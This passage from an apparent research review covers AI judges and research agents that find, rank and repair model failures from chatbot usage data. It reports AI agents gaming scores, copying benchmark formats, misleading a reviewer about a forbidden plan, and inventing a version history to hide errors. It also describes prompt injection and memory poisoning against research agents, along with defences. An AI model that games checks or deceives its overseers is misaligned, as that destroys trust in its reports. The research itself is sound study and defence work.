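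Other comparisons with human experts show that accuracy depends on what a judge has to decide. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model rated the harm in 100 simulated counselling dialogues from 1 to 5, and two experts judged whether each dialogue was harmful. When scores of 2 or more were counted as harmful, the model agreed with the experts 78% to 87% of the time. But Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.33 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was much lower because most of the dialogues were harmful, which makes chance agreement common. Two raters who each call 85% of dialogues harmful at random will agree on about 75% of them. The comparison also can't show whether dialogues scored 4 were more harmful than those scored 3, because the experts gave only yes-or-no answers.

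Sharma and colleagues compared the model's severity ratings with human ratings, and more than 95% fell within one level. But their scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so a judge that always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only on severe cases.

Errors at the top of a scale matter most for ranking. *FUSE* (2026) compared a judge with three experts in chemical and biological safety on 100 items, using two measures. The judge ranked the items much as the experts did. When scoring how well a model's defences held up, it underestimated the danger most where the experts considered the model least safe. When scoring how harmful the content was, it came closest to the experts on the worst items. A developer therefore can't apply one correction to all of a judge's scores. The experts also did not fully agree with each other. One was consistently stricter than the others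 and scored in steps of five.

A judge can also score a conversation correctly but misidentify what went wrong. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), human raters and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50 scenarios from 1 to 5, and the model was within a point of the human average in 84% of them. Both also chose from a list of specific faults to justify their scores, and those choices hardly matched (F1 of 0.11). Only eight of the scenarios were clear failures, so the F1 is uncertain. If it is even roughly right, it is a serious problem for discovery, because the judge's description of the fault determines which cluster a conversation ends up in. Researchers could then investigate the wrong cause even when the judge has correctly identified the bad conversations.

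### From single diagnoses to failure patterns

Clustering by topic can split one failure across several groups. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) groups failures by mechanism instead. For each failure, a model writes a description of what went wrong, and an embedding model encodes the question and description together. A clustering algorithm then finds dense groups and sets aside cases that fit none. To name a group, a model reads three typical failures and several from the group's edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. Comparing the pairs helps it avoid describing the group too broadly. For example, if an assistant confidently gives outdated earthquake news but correctly warns that its train times may be out of date, "relies on stale information" is too broad.

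Huang and colleagues used generated questions with answers that software could check. Real conversations rarely have such answers, so an AI judge would have to decide which neighbouring conversations were successes, and any mistakes it made would make the group's boundary less accurate. The cases that the algorithm sets aside also deserve attention because, although some are noise, they would include a new failure that has happened only twice.

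### What should count in a ranking?

A developer that finds hundreds of failure patterns can't fix them all at once. It can rank them by how common and harmful they are, whether they are growing, and how hard they are to fix.

Prevalence is the easiest to count, but an average over all traffic can hide a failure that mostly affects one kind of user. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1% in software development. Software made up about 40% of usage, so it pulled the overall rate down. A developer that ranked failures only by their overall rate might not learn how common the problem is in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

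Severity scales differ in what they measure. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) graded 547 failures of coding tools from 1 to 5, combining the damage with the work needed to undo it. An agent that deleted 3,000 lines of working code scored 5. One that invented a version history to conceal its errors scored 4, because the damage was severe but recoverable. Sharma and colleagues instead rated how far a behaviour went, and separately recorded whether the user was vulnerable, for example in a mental health crisis. With separate ratings, a developer can decide openly whether the same flattering reply should count as more serious when the user is in crisis.

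Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the failures they studied, about 60%, as high or critical. That share can't be applied to everyday use, because the failures came from problem reports on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and people are much more likely to report a deleted database than an ugly variable name. A developer that ranks failures by complaints will have the same bias.

Trend matters because a rare failure may not stay rare. A pattern that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 responses and doubles each month will pass 200 per 100,000 in a little over five months. But small counts are noisy. A pattern might appear four times in one sample and eight times in the next sample of the same size. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, 12 occurrences would split at least that unevenly about 39% of the time.

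A clear rise can still be hard to interpret. In more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that harmful potential increased between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The timing roughly matched the release of two new Claude models, but the people who gave ratings may also have changed. As models improve, users also have fewer basic errors to report, so other problems make up a larger share of the ratings. A research agent that responded by studying the new models could spend weeks investigating a rise caused by a change in who gave ratings.

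Ease of repair can reverse a ranking based on harm alone. If a one-line instruction would stop a minor annoyance today, it makes little sense to wait until researchers have solved a much worse problem that will take months. A ranking could account for this by dividing the estimated harm a repair would prevent by the weeks of work it needs. But hard problems can then stay at the bottom of the list indefinitely, and some of them are hard because they are deeply rooted in how the model was trained.

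### How the weights decide the order

Any single score also has to say how much worse one level of severity is than another. Suppose that judges have found three patterns in an assistant's responses, and use Sheahan's scale from 0 to 7:

- needless offers to continue, in 200 of every 100,000 responses, at severity 1
- confirmation of a user's delusions, in 5 of every 100,000, at severity 6
- substantial help towards a mass-casualty weapon, in 0.01 of every 100,000, at severity 7.

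These rates and grades are invented. Potts and Sudhof cite an estimate that ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If each message got one response, these rates would mean that every day there were 5.2 million needless offers, 130,000 responses that confirm a delusion and 260 that help with a weapon.

The simplest score multiplies rate by severity. The offers come first with 200 points, the delusions get 30 and the weapons help gets 0.07. By this score, one confirmed delusion is as bad as six needless offers, which few people would accept.

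Another option is to weight severity as a power of ten, so that each level counts ten times as much as the one below. With the same data, this nearly reverses the order of priorities. The delusions now lead with 5 million points (5 × 10⁶), the weapons help has 100,000 and the offers come last with 2,000.

| Weight for severity | Needless offers | Confirmed delusions | Weapons help | Top priority |
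|---|---|---|---|---|
| The severity score itself | 200 | 30 | 0.07 | Offers |
| Doubles with each level | 400 | 320 | 1.3 | Offers |
| Triples with each level | 600 | 3,645 | 22 | Delusions |
| Ten times with each level | 2,000 | 5 million | 100,000 | Delusions |
| A thousand times with each level | 200,000 | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ | Weapons help |

The confirmed delusions overtake the needless offers in the ranking once each level is about 2.1 times as bad as the one below. The weapons help overtakes the offers at about 5.2 times, and the delusions only at 500. More usage data would make the three rates more precise, but would not show which multiplier is right. Choosing one is a value judgement about how many needless offers, or how many confirmed delusions, are as bad as one case of help with a weapon. Agreement between an AI judge and human experts on the scores doesn't settle the choice either,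 because the experts may agree that a case is a 6 and disagree about how much worse a 6 is than a 5.

The ranking also depends on whether it accounts for the effort of repair. If each severity level is three times as bad as the last, the delusions have about six times as many points as the offers. But if the delusions would take ten weeks to fix and the offers one, fixing the offers gives more benefit per week of work (600 points against 365).

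Steep weights also magnify the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly gives one needless offer in a hundred a severity of 6, those errors alone add 2 million points under the power-of-ten weights. The needless offers, which should score 2,000 points, then rank above the weapons help. If the judge rates a confirmed delusion as a 5 instead of a 6, the pattern loses nine-tenths of its score, compared with a sixth under the simple multiplication. A developer that uses steep weights should therefore have people check a sample of the most severe ratings before acting on the ranking.

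The rates of the rarest failures are mostly guesswork. A sample of 250,000 responses would probably contain no cases of weapons help, but finding none would rule out only rates above about 1.2 per 100,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, weapons help would score 12 million under the power-of-ten weights and rank first.

A developer could avoid this by keeping the most severe failures out of the scored list and sending each one to a person, however rare. The developer would then have to decide which failures are severe enough to qualify and how much researcher time to reserve for them.

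## What changes when an AI agent asks its own questions of usage data?

A ranked list of failure patterns doesn't explain why they occur, so an investigator usually has to go back to the usage data with narrower questions, such as when a pattern started and in what kind of conversation. Anthropic's staff refine the wording of such questions over several weeks. A research agent could ask hundreds in an afternoon, choosing each one based on the last answer. Protections and statistical habits that suit occasional studies by people begin to fail at that speed.

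No developer appears to have published an interface that lets a research agent query a chatbot's conversations in this way, but related systems exist. *LAFA* (2025) presents language-model agents that take questions in plain language and run privacy-preserving analytics on data held in many separate places. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) surveys agents that work with private data. The simplest translate one request into one database query, which a person could read before it runs. The most autonomous choose their own analyses and combine results over many steps that nobody watches. A research agent looking for the cause of a failure would be of the autonomous kind.

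### A possible query interface

The closest working precedent is Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers. The researchers wrote the questions and received cluster descriptions for the open-ended ones and totals for the multiple-choice and numerical ones, but they couldn't run queries themselves. Anthropic's staff reviewed each study's design, ran the study, and edited or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of its clusters.

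An interface for agents could keep the same basic design and offer a few more kinds of request:

| Request | Example | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Count | How many responses promise work after the reply ends? | A total with noise added |
| Comparison | Is the rate higher for documents of over 50 pages? | Two noisy rates |
| Open question | What were users doing when they received these promises? | Names, descriptions and rough sizes of clusters above the minimum |
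| Trend | Which clusters have grown fastest this month? | A ranked list |
| Example | What might a conversation in this cluster look like? | An artificial conversation |

Ordinary software would sit between the agent and the conversations. It would accept only these kinds of request, apply the minimum cluster sizes and refuse further questions once the agent had used up its privacy budget. Lahjouji and Colaco find that protections are fragile when they depend on a model behaving correctly, so giving the agent full access to the database and telling it to be discreet would be risky.

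The artificial conversations would show the agent roughly what a failure looks like. A model would write them from the cluster's description alone, since a light rewrite of a real conversation could reveal who wrote it. Anthropic already uses usage data in a similar way. Willison mentions training data based on users' topics. According to an online index of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a study of that model's welfare also used clusters from Claude.ai as starting points for simulated conversations. Such examples repeat any errors in the description. If it mentions long manuscripts, every example will involve one, even if length has nothing to do with the failure.

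The software would also log each question's exact wording, the sample it covered, the answer, the privacy loss and the hypothesis the agent was testing. It would need to include tests that found nothing, because readers can't judge a striking result without knowing how many other tests the agent ran. The log needs protection too, since a narrow question can itself describe a person. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that lets an outside firm check an agent's actions by scoring them in encrypted form.

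### An illustration: one rising cluster

The investigation below is invented, including its numbers.

In April, a cluster called "assistant promises to deliver a finished document later" grows faster than any other. Cluster sizes are an unreliable guide to frequency, so the agent asks for a count from a classifier with fixed categories, using a sample of one million responses from each month. False promises have risen from 40 to 110 per 100,000 responses. The agent lists four possible explanations:

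- The developer released a new model in April, and it makes more false promises.
- More people are asking for help with long documents, where such promises have always been common.
- The promises are true, because more people are using a feature that runs tasks at a set time.
- The developer changed the classifier.

The log shows that the same classifier produced both counts, which rules out the last explanation. The agent then asks for the count again, excluding conversations in which the scheduling feature was available. The count barely changes, so the promises really are false. Next, the agent splits the responses by document length.

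| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that concern long documents | 2% | 5% |
| False promises per 100,000 responses on long documents | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| False promises per 100,000 other responses | 10 | 10 |
| False promises per 100,000 responses overall | 40 | 110 |

If only the share of long documents had changed, the overall rate would have risen to about 85, so that change accounts for nearly two-thirds of the increase. The rest comes from a higher rate among long documents. The new model does not seem to be the cause, because the developer had randomly assigned half of April's users to the old model, and the agent finds the same rate for both models.

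The agent then notices that both models received new standing instructions in April, and that these mention the scheduling feature. Perhaps the instructions lead the models to offer to work later even in chats where the feature is unavailable. More counting can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of anything else that changed the same day, because every user got the new instructions at once.

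So the agent sets the usage data aside and runs an experiment. It writes 2,000 artificial requests, half about long documents and half about short ones, and randomly gives each the old or the new instructions. An AI judge then reads the replies without knowing which instructions applied. For long documents, the model makes false promises in 60 of 500 replies under the old instructions and 105 of 500 under the new ones. If the instructions made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than once in 5,000 experiments. For short documents, false promises are rare under both sets of instructions.

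The experiment is good evidence that the new wording causes false promises. It doesn't show how much of April's rise the wording caused, because the agent wrote its requests to provoke the failure and got far more false promises than real users do. The agent needed only about a dozen questions about users to reach this point, though a less disciplined agent might have asked a thousand.

### How harmless answers can expose one person

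Suppose the interface withholds any count below 25. An agent asks how many users received a false promise while working on a novel and gets 240. It asks again, leaving out novels set in a lighthouse, and gets 239, so exactly one of these users is writing a lighthouse novel. It then asks both questions about users who also mentioned depression and gets 31 and 30. Anyone who knows who is writing the lighthouse novel can work out that this person told a chatbot about depression. All four counts were above the minimum, and the agent may only have been testing whether unusual settings confuse the model.

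Lahjouji and Colaco call this compositional leakage, in which several permitted answers together disclose something that none of them discloses alone. They identify it as one of the two risks that existing controls cover least. In a simpler example from Anthropic's threat model, a report states that 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29% medium. The reader can work out that the remaining conversation showed high frustration, even though the system withheld that figure. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy harm unless it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

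Anthropic also argues that combining several of its studies is not an effective way to identify anyone, because each study uses its own random sample and time period. It would reconsider if it ran several studies on one sample or followed usage over time. An agent investigating a failure would have reason to do both, first by asking follow-up questions about the conversations that looked suspicious and then by checking whether the failure persisted.

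Differential privacy addresses the problem by counting every answer against a total privacy budget. If a budget of ε = 1 is divided evenly among 100 counting questions, each question gets ε = 0.01. If each user contributes only once, adding or removing a person changes a count by at most 1. The usual method then adds noise from a Laplace distribution that is symmetrical around zero, with a scale of 1 ÷ ε. At ε = 0.01, the scale is 100 and the standard deviation is √2 times that, or about 141.

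This much noise protects the lighthouse novelist, but it also hides a real pattern of 35 cases. About 70% of the time, the noise would shift the answer by more than 35 in one direction or the other. If the agent asked about a failure that had never happened, it would still get an answer of 35 or more about 35% of the time.

Adding up the ε of each question overstates the total loss, because it assumes that every answer reveals as much as it can about the same person. In practice, some of the random errors offset each other. Under tighter composition rules that account for this, the total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions. These rules require the designer to accept a nonzero δ, which slightly weakens the protection. The table compares the two approaches for a total ε of 1, with δ set at one in a million for the tighter rule.

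| Number of questions | Standard deviation of the noise, simple addition | Standard deviation, tighter rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | No benefit |
| 10 | 14 | No benefit |
| 100 | 141 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 1,414 | 243 |

The tighter rule starts to help at about 30 questions. Even with that rule, 100 questions leave too much noise to detect 35 cases reliably. Analysts can get somewhat better results with other kinds of noise and more exact accounting, such as Rényi differential privacy.

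The number of questions an agent will need is also unknown in advance. *AVEC* (2025), which proposes a way to set a budget for each query on the user's own device, cites two tools for this: privacy odometers, which keep a running total of privacy loss, and privacy filters, which stop the questions before that total exceeds a fixed limit. An agent could then use little of the budget on early guesses and save most of it for the comparison that matters.

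An agent can make its privacy budget last longer in several ways. A question that sorts users into separate groups, such as ten ranges of document length, uses no more of the budget than a single count because each user falls into only one group. Lahjouji and Colaco describe "utility-first" methods, in which the analyst states how accurate an answer needs to be and the system uses the least privacy budget that achieves it. An agent that could tolerate a standard deviation of 100 would use only about 0.014 of its budget on a count. They also describe differentially private synthetic data, which uses the budget once, when a developer creates it. An agent can then query the data without using any more, though a rare failure may not appear in it.

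A larger sample helps most, because the noise doesn't grow with it. A failure that occurs 35 times in 100,000 responses would occur about 3,500 times in ten million, and noise of 141 would hardly matter. However, the noise stays at 141 only if each user contributes once. Counting up to ten conversations from each person, while still protecting the person as a whole, would require ten times as much noise. The budget also doesn't reset each month for people who use the assistant every month.

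The privacy budget also covers only answers with added noise. Clio's cluster descriptions have no formal privacy guarantee, which Anthropic attributes to the difficulty of applying one to rich text. If an agent received both noisy counts and cluster descriptions like these, the session as a whole would have no formal guarantee. Lahjouji and Colaco consider this the field's most important technical gap, since no framework yet combines a privacy budget with access rules and protections on retrieved text.

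### Fifty false alarms in a thousand tests

If an agent tests 1,000 false hypotheses at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 should look true by chance. It might report, for example, that false promises are more common on Sundays or in conversations about gardening. If the agent also tests 20 real effects and detects 80% of them, it has 16 real findings out of 66, so about three-quarters of what it reports is wrong. Noise added for privacy produces more false positives if the tests don't account for it.

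The traditional correction is to require stronger evidence from each test. If the agent divides the 5% threshold by 1,000 and accepts only results below 0.005%, it has at most a 5% chance of even one false alarm. But a real effect that it would have detected 80% of the time now has only about a 10% chance of being detected. To get back to 80%, the agent would need about three times as much data. A milder correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. This suits a search for leads better because a few wrong leads are tolerable.

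These corrections are simplest to apply when the agent lists its hypotheses before it sees the data. An investigating agent instead chooses them as it goes. For example, it learns that false promises are common with long documents, then tries long documents in Spanish, then long documents in Spanish that contain tables. Each choice depends on chance patterns in the sample it has already examined, so there is no fixed list of hypotheses to correct for.

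Fresh data solve much of this problem, and a busy chat service receives them every day. The agent can explore March's conversations as freely as its privacy budget allows, write down a hypothesis and a test, and run the test once on April's. If it retests all 66 alarms at the 5% level, about 13 of the 16 real effects should pass, along with only two or three of the 50 false alarms.

This works less well for rare failures, because each retest may need more than a million new responses. The model may also change between the two samples, and a real effect can then disappear before the agent confirms it. A developer will therefore be tempted to check many hypotheses against one holdout set, data that the agent can't explore.

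Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how reusing a holdout set can appear to confirm a pattern that does not exist. They generated 20,000 artificial records, each with 10,000 attributes and a randomly chosen label, so nothing could predict the labels with better than 50% accuracy. They used half the records for training and half as a holdout set. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both halves. The holdout set was no longer an independent test because the analyst had used it to choose the attributes.

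Their remedy, the reusable holdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout data. Suppose an agent finds that 60% of false promises in its training data involve documents of over 50 pages. It submits that figure, and the algorithm compares it with the holdout set. If the two figures are close, the algorithm returns the training figure, and the agent learns only that its finding held up. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, the algorithm returns the holdout figure with noise added and deducts one unit from a budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops returning figures.

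This method relies on differential privacy, which adds noise to each answer so that the answer would be almost the same without any one record. Overfitting means mistaking accidents of which records were sampled for real patterns. The noisy answers can't reveal much about those accidents, so the analyst can't build the next hypothesis on them. The guarantee still holds when each question depends on earlier answers. The same noise can therefore protect users and limit overfitting.

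When Dwork and colleagues repeated their experiment with the reusable holdout, the analyst no longer overfitted to the holdout data. Confirming a finding uses up almost none of the holdout set's capacity for further checks, so the number of questions the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the size of the set, as long as the number of failed checks grows more slowly than the square of that size.

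The proven guarantee is very conservative, however. For 1,000 questions, a tolerance of four percentage points, 95% confidence and an allowance of one failed check, the proof requires nearly 11 million records. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment with 10,000 records, and note that the values in the proof are not intended for direct use.

A tolerance of four percentage points is also far too coarse to check whether a failure occurs in 35 or 70 of every 100,000 responses. The method would suit questions about conversations that already contain the failure, such as whether 40% or 60% of them involve long documents. An agent that generates many poor hypotheses would quickly use up its budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes an alternative that can test a wider class of hypotheses, and suggests using it to confirm findings an analyst has made on a separate exploration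 set.

None of these methods corrects an error that recurs in every sample. If a classifier mistakes jokes about deadlines for promises, it will do so in April as well as in March. In its pilot, Anthropic withheld all the results of one question from the Oxford group because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading descriptions. A fresh sample would probably have produced similar descriptions. Moving to a controlled experiment helps if the agent checks the replies in a different way, but not if it relies on the same faulty judge.

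### Conversations written to mislead the agent

Users write the data that the agent studies, so some of them could write it to influence the agent's conclusions. Anthropic considered whether someone might plant conversations to make a topic look more common than it is, and classed this as a threat to the research rather than to privacy. It judged this impractical, as it did planting conversations to expose someone, mainly because the dates are secret and the sampling is random.

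Neither obstacle would do much to stop an attack on a continuous loop. If the loop samples conversations every week, an attacker doesn't need to guess the date. Random sampling can keep one person's conversation out of a study, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from changing how often a failure appears in the sample. At 2.6 billion responses a day, the figure used earlier for ChatGPT, a failure that occurs in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses would occur about 44,000 times daily. Someone who provoked it another 44,000 times a day would roughly double its apparent rate in a random sample of any size. That is a lot of traffic, but Annamalai and colleagues, citing a September 2026 threat report by Anthropic, say that malicious actors routinely send very large numbers of conversations.

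An invented trend would waste the agent's time, but an attacker could do more damage by influencing how the agent fixes the model. For example, people who want a model to help with something dangerous could fill their conversations with complaints about needless refusals, hoping the agent would train the model to refuse less.

A developer can make it harder for an attacker to skew usage data by counting accounts instead of conversations and by limiting how much any one account can contribute. It can also check whether a pattern appears among long-established accounts as well as new ones, and whether many of the conversations have suspiciously similar wording. Differential privacy limits each user's influence, but an attacker with a thousand accounts can have up to a thousand times as much. A controlled experiment can show whether a failure is real but not whether it is common, because an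 attacker may have provoked a real failure thousands of times.

Planted text can also contain instructions. Language models don't reliably distinguish text they should analyse from commands they should follow, and an attack that exploits this is called prompt injection. In the attack by Annamalai and colleagues, planted instructions survived one model's summary and affected what the next model wrote.

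The consequences could be worse for a research agent than for a tool that only writes reports. If the agent follows a malicious instruction, it might ignore a failure, ask questions that single out a person, or change an experiment. If it keeps notes between investigations, an instruction that gets into them once could affect its work for months. Lahjouji and Colaco call this memory poisoning and recommend limiting what each task can read from memory and recording where each entry came from.

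The main general defence is to separate the models that read users' words from the agent that can act. A model that reads conversations should have no tools and should return only a number or a choice from a fixed list, which leaves little room to pass an instruction to the agent. The agent should have only the permissions its current task requires. Another defence is information-flow control, in which software labels each piece of data and blocks it from going anywhere its label doesn't allow. Lahjouji and Colaco consider this the most useful single control because it covers leaks that build up over several steps.

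Fixed lists leave out failures that nobody anticipated, so an agent looking for new failures needs some free text, which can carry instructions. A developer could have an isolated model write the descriptions and treat them as untrusted, so that nothing in them could give the agent new permissions or change the rules for its queries. Some secure designs also fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, but an agent investigating failures has to change its plan as it learns. The agent could still believe a false description, though these controls can limit what it can do as a result.

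## Can agents turn a reported pattern into a working fix?

When a failure pattern comes from the model's weights and not just its standing instructions, fixing it requires writing training examples, retraining the model and checking that it hasn't become worse at something else. Several groups showed in 2026 that agents can do this, mostly on small models. But each group's agents started with something a privacy-preserving usage report leaves out, such as a complete bad conversation, a set of benchmarks or a log of labelled errors.

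### Starting from one bad conversation

A3, the agent built by Zhang and colleagues, needs only one example of a failure. For each kind of failure, it ran ten rounds of five or six hypotheses each, which produced 2,000 to 2,400 queries, half of them harmless. One of the failures was sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user disputes it. In the harmless queries for sycophancy, the assistant's first answer was wrong, and the model was supposed to accept the correction.

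The agent trains the model on 70% of this material and uses another 20%, drawn from the same hypotheses, to compare versions of the model. The last 10% comes from hypotheses that differ markedly from the others, so it tests whether the repair works on unfamiliar forms of the failure. Over 30 rounds, the agent adjusts the learning rate, the mixture of examples and other settings based on earlier results. It trains a small set of added weights without changing the original ones.

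Zhang and colleagues also tested the repairs on benchmarks that the agent had not written. The model was Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Outside benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 68.0% | 42.0% |
| Political neutrality (higher is better) | 45.7% | 70.4% |

These are large improvements, and the model's scores on two tests of general ability barely changed. But the agent's own tests made the repair look much more successful than the outside benchmark did. The repaired model failed 5.3% of the time on the sycophancy hypotheses the agent had set aside, compared with 42% on the benchmark. The two tests differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much the generated tests missed. Still, a developer that looked only at the generated tests would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

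Retraining the model worked much better than giving it examples to read. When the agent put 20 chosen examples in the prompt, the model still failed 35% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also tried training on published anti-sycophancy data, which made the model worse, and concluded that A3's data were more comprehensive. That comparison was somewhat unfair to the published data, because the researchers reused the settings that had worked best for A3's data, and the best settings depend on the dataset.

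Another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, was harder to repair. It lost general ability so easily during training that the agent filled 85% of the training mix with ordinary material, leaving 15% to address the failure. Its rate of sycophancy fell by just over 2%. The result could have been far worse without an agent to adjust the settings, since those chosen by hand for Qwen cut Llama's score on a knowledge benchmark from 46% to 12%. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding safety examples to a model's general post-training instead of retraining a finished model.

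### Ten failures that already had benchmarks

A3 chooses data and settings for one kind of training. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), also invent the training method.

Four agents first survey the literature on a failure. Five research agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, then work on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chooses a method and writes a short paper describing it. A monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies the answers of a stronger model. If the method passes, the agent trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scores the result. The agent can't revise its paper once it knows the score, which stops it from inventing a rationale to fit. The agents share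 their scores and code on a forum.

Each failure has three to five benchmarks that count towards the score. For each one, the program calculates how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method has closed:

closed = (score − baseline) ÷ (optimum − baseline).

On one hallucination benchmark, the untrained model scored 0.577 out of a possible 1. A method that raised the score to 0.75 would close about 41% of the gap to a perfect score (0.173 ÷ 0.423).

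The program then takes the geometric mean of these fractions. Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third. An ordinary average would be 55%, but the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three fractions multiplied together, is only 32%. If even one benchmark doesn't improve, the method scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving only the easy ones.

By this measure, the best methods that Chen and colleagues report made progress on all ten failures, though not equally.

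| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressed | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
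| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

In their winning method for deception, the agents put a true or a false statement into otherwise identical prompts, then trained the model to correct the false statement and carry on from the true one. Because the prompts differed only in whether the statement was true, the model couldn't just learn to contradict whatever it read. The best human proposal used the same basic idea of training the model to give the same answers under pressure as it already gave without pressure.

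Each failure had a held-out test that the agents never saw, and the top method also beat the untrained model on all ten. This is stronger evidence for some failures than for others. The prompt injection test used a different setting, in which the model uses tools, but the power seeking test used new games from a benchmark the agents had already optimised against.

Chen and colleagues also ran Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI auditor holds conversations with a model to elicit and score bad behaviour. Petri is a better check because they did not use its scores to choose the methods. The repaired models behaved better than the originals on almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

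All ten repaired models scored lower on a test of following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, which the headline results don't show. The methods still passed the capability check because, with 200 prompts, it reliably rejects only losses greater than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

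Losses of that size could add up in a loop that repairs one failure after another. If each of five repairs caused a six-point loss and the developer compared each new model only with the previous one, every repair could pass while the total loss reached 30 points. Comparing every new model with the original would catch this.

The paper now has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. It no longer includes "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers have already defined and measured. The text also includes some qualifiers, such as "largely" in the conclusion that the methods preserve general ability, and "one-shot" in the description of the human proposals used for comparison.

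### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours per idea and had to follow the same rules as the agents. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. On average, the agents needed 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea.

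The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, which was a severe disadvantage because an idea that failed on a single benchmark scored zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents could keep the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of the winning score would be luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

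On deception, the agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average human idea or the best one. Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. But it also says that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea, which a researcher proposed without running an experiment. That would put the human idea somewhere between about 60% and 70%, fairly close to the agents' result.

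The agents have a clearer advantage on cost. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each would cost about $960, not counting the GPUs. One researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200 at the $150 an hour that the study paid.

Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need experienced researchers to guide them on problems like these. People would still have to choose or build a benchmark for a new failure pattern found in usage data.

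### Do the methods work on production models?

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), gives a reason for caution about moving from small models to large ones. In it, agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. This stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than the weaker model, and 1 means it does as well as it could have if trained on correct answers.

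Two researchers scored 0.23 after seven days. Nine agents then worked for another five days, a combined 800 hours, and scored 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but their second-best method worsened performance on code.

When Anthropic applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. It tried only one idea and used a simple scoring method, so the trial doesn't rule out that such methods can transfer. But Anthropic also observes that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and datasets they are given. The agents described in the full report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), could therefore have found a very good solution to a problem specific to two small models.

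Chen and colleagues avoided this difficulty in one experiment by having an agent work directly on a large model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could write training data but not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the safety gap in Petri audits of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

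The agent needed only about 2,400 training examples, but the early model had already had some training on alignment-related data, so the result was not due to those examples alone. The agent also optimised for Petri's scores, which makes Petri a less independent check here than in the experiments on small models. The released model's training presumably had to improve many things besides these ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

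In any loop, repairing one failure can make another worse, so Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the ten failures. They also rejected solutions that made the model refuse more harmless requests or become more aware that it was being tested. Without that last condition, an agent could raise its score by producing a model that behaves well only in audits.

### Agents that cheated

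After each run, a monitor read the agents' full records, including their reasoning, and a second review confirmed any suspicion. This process found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, an agent wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases fell into more than one group.

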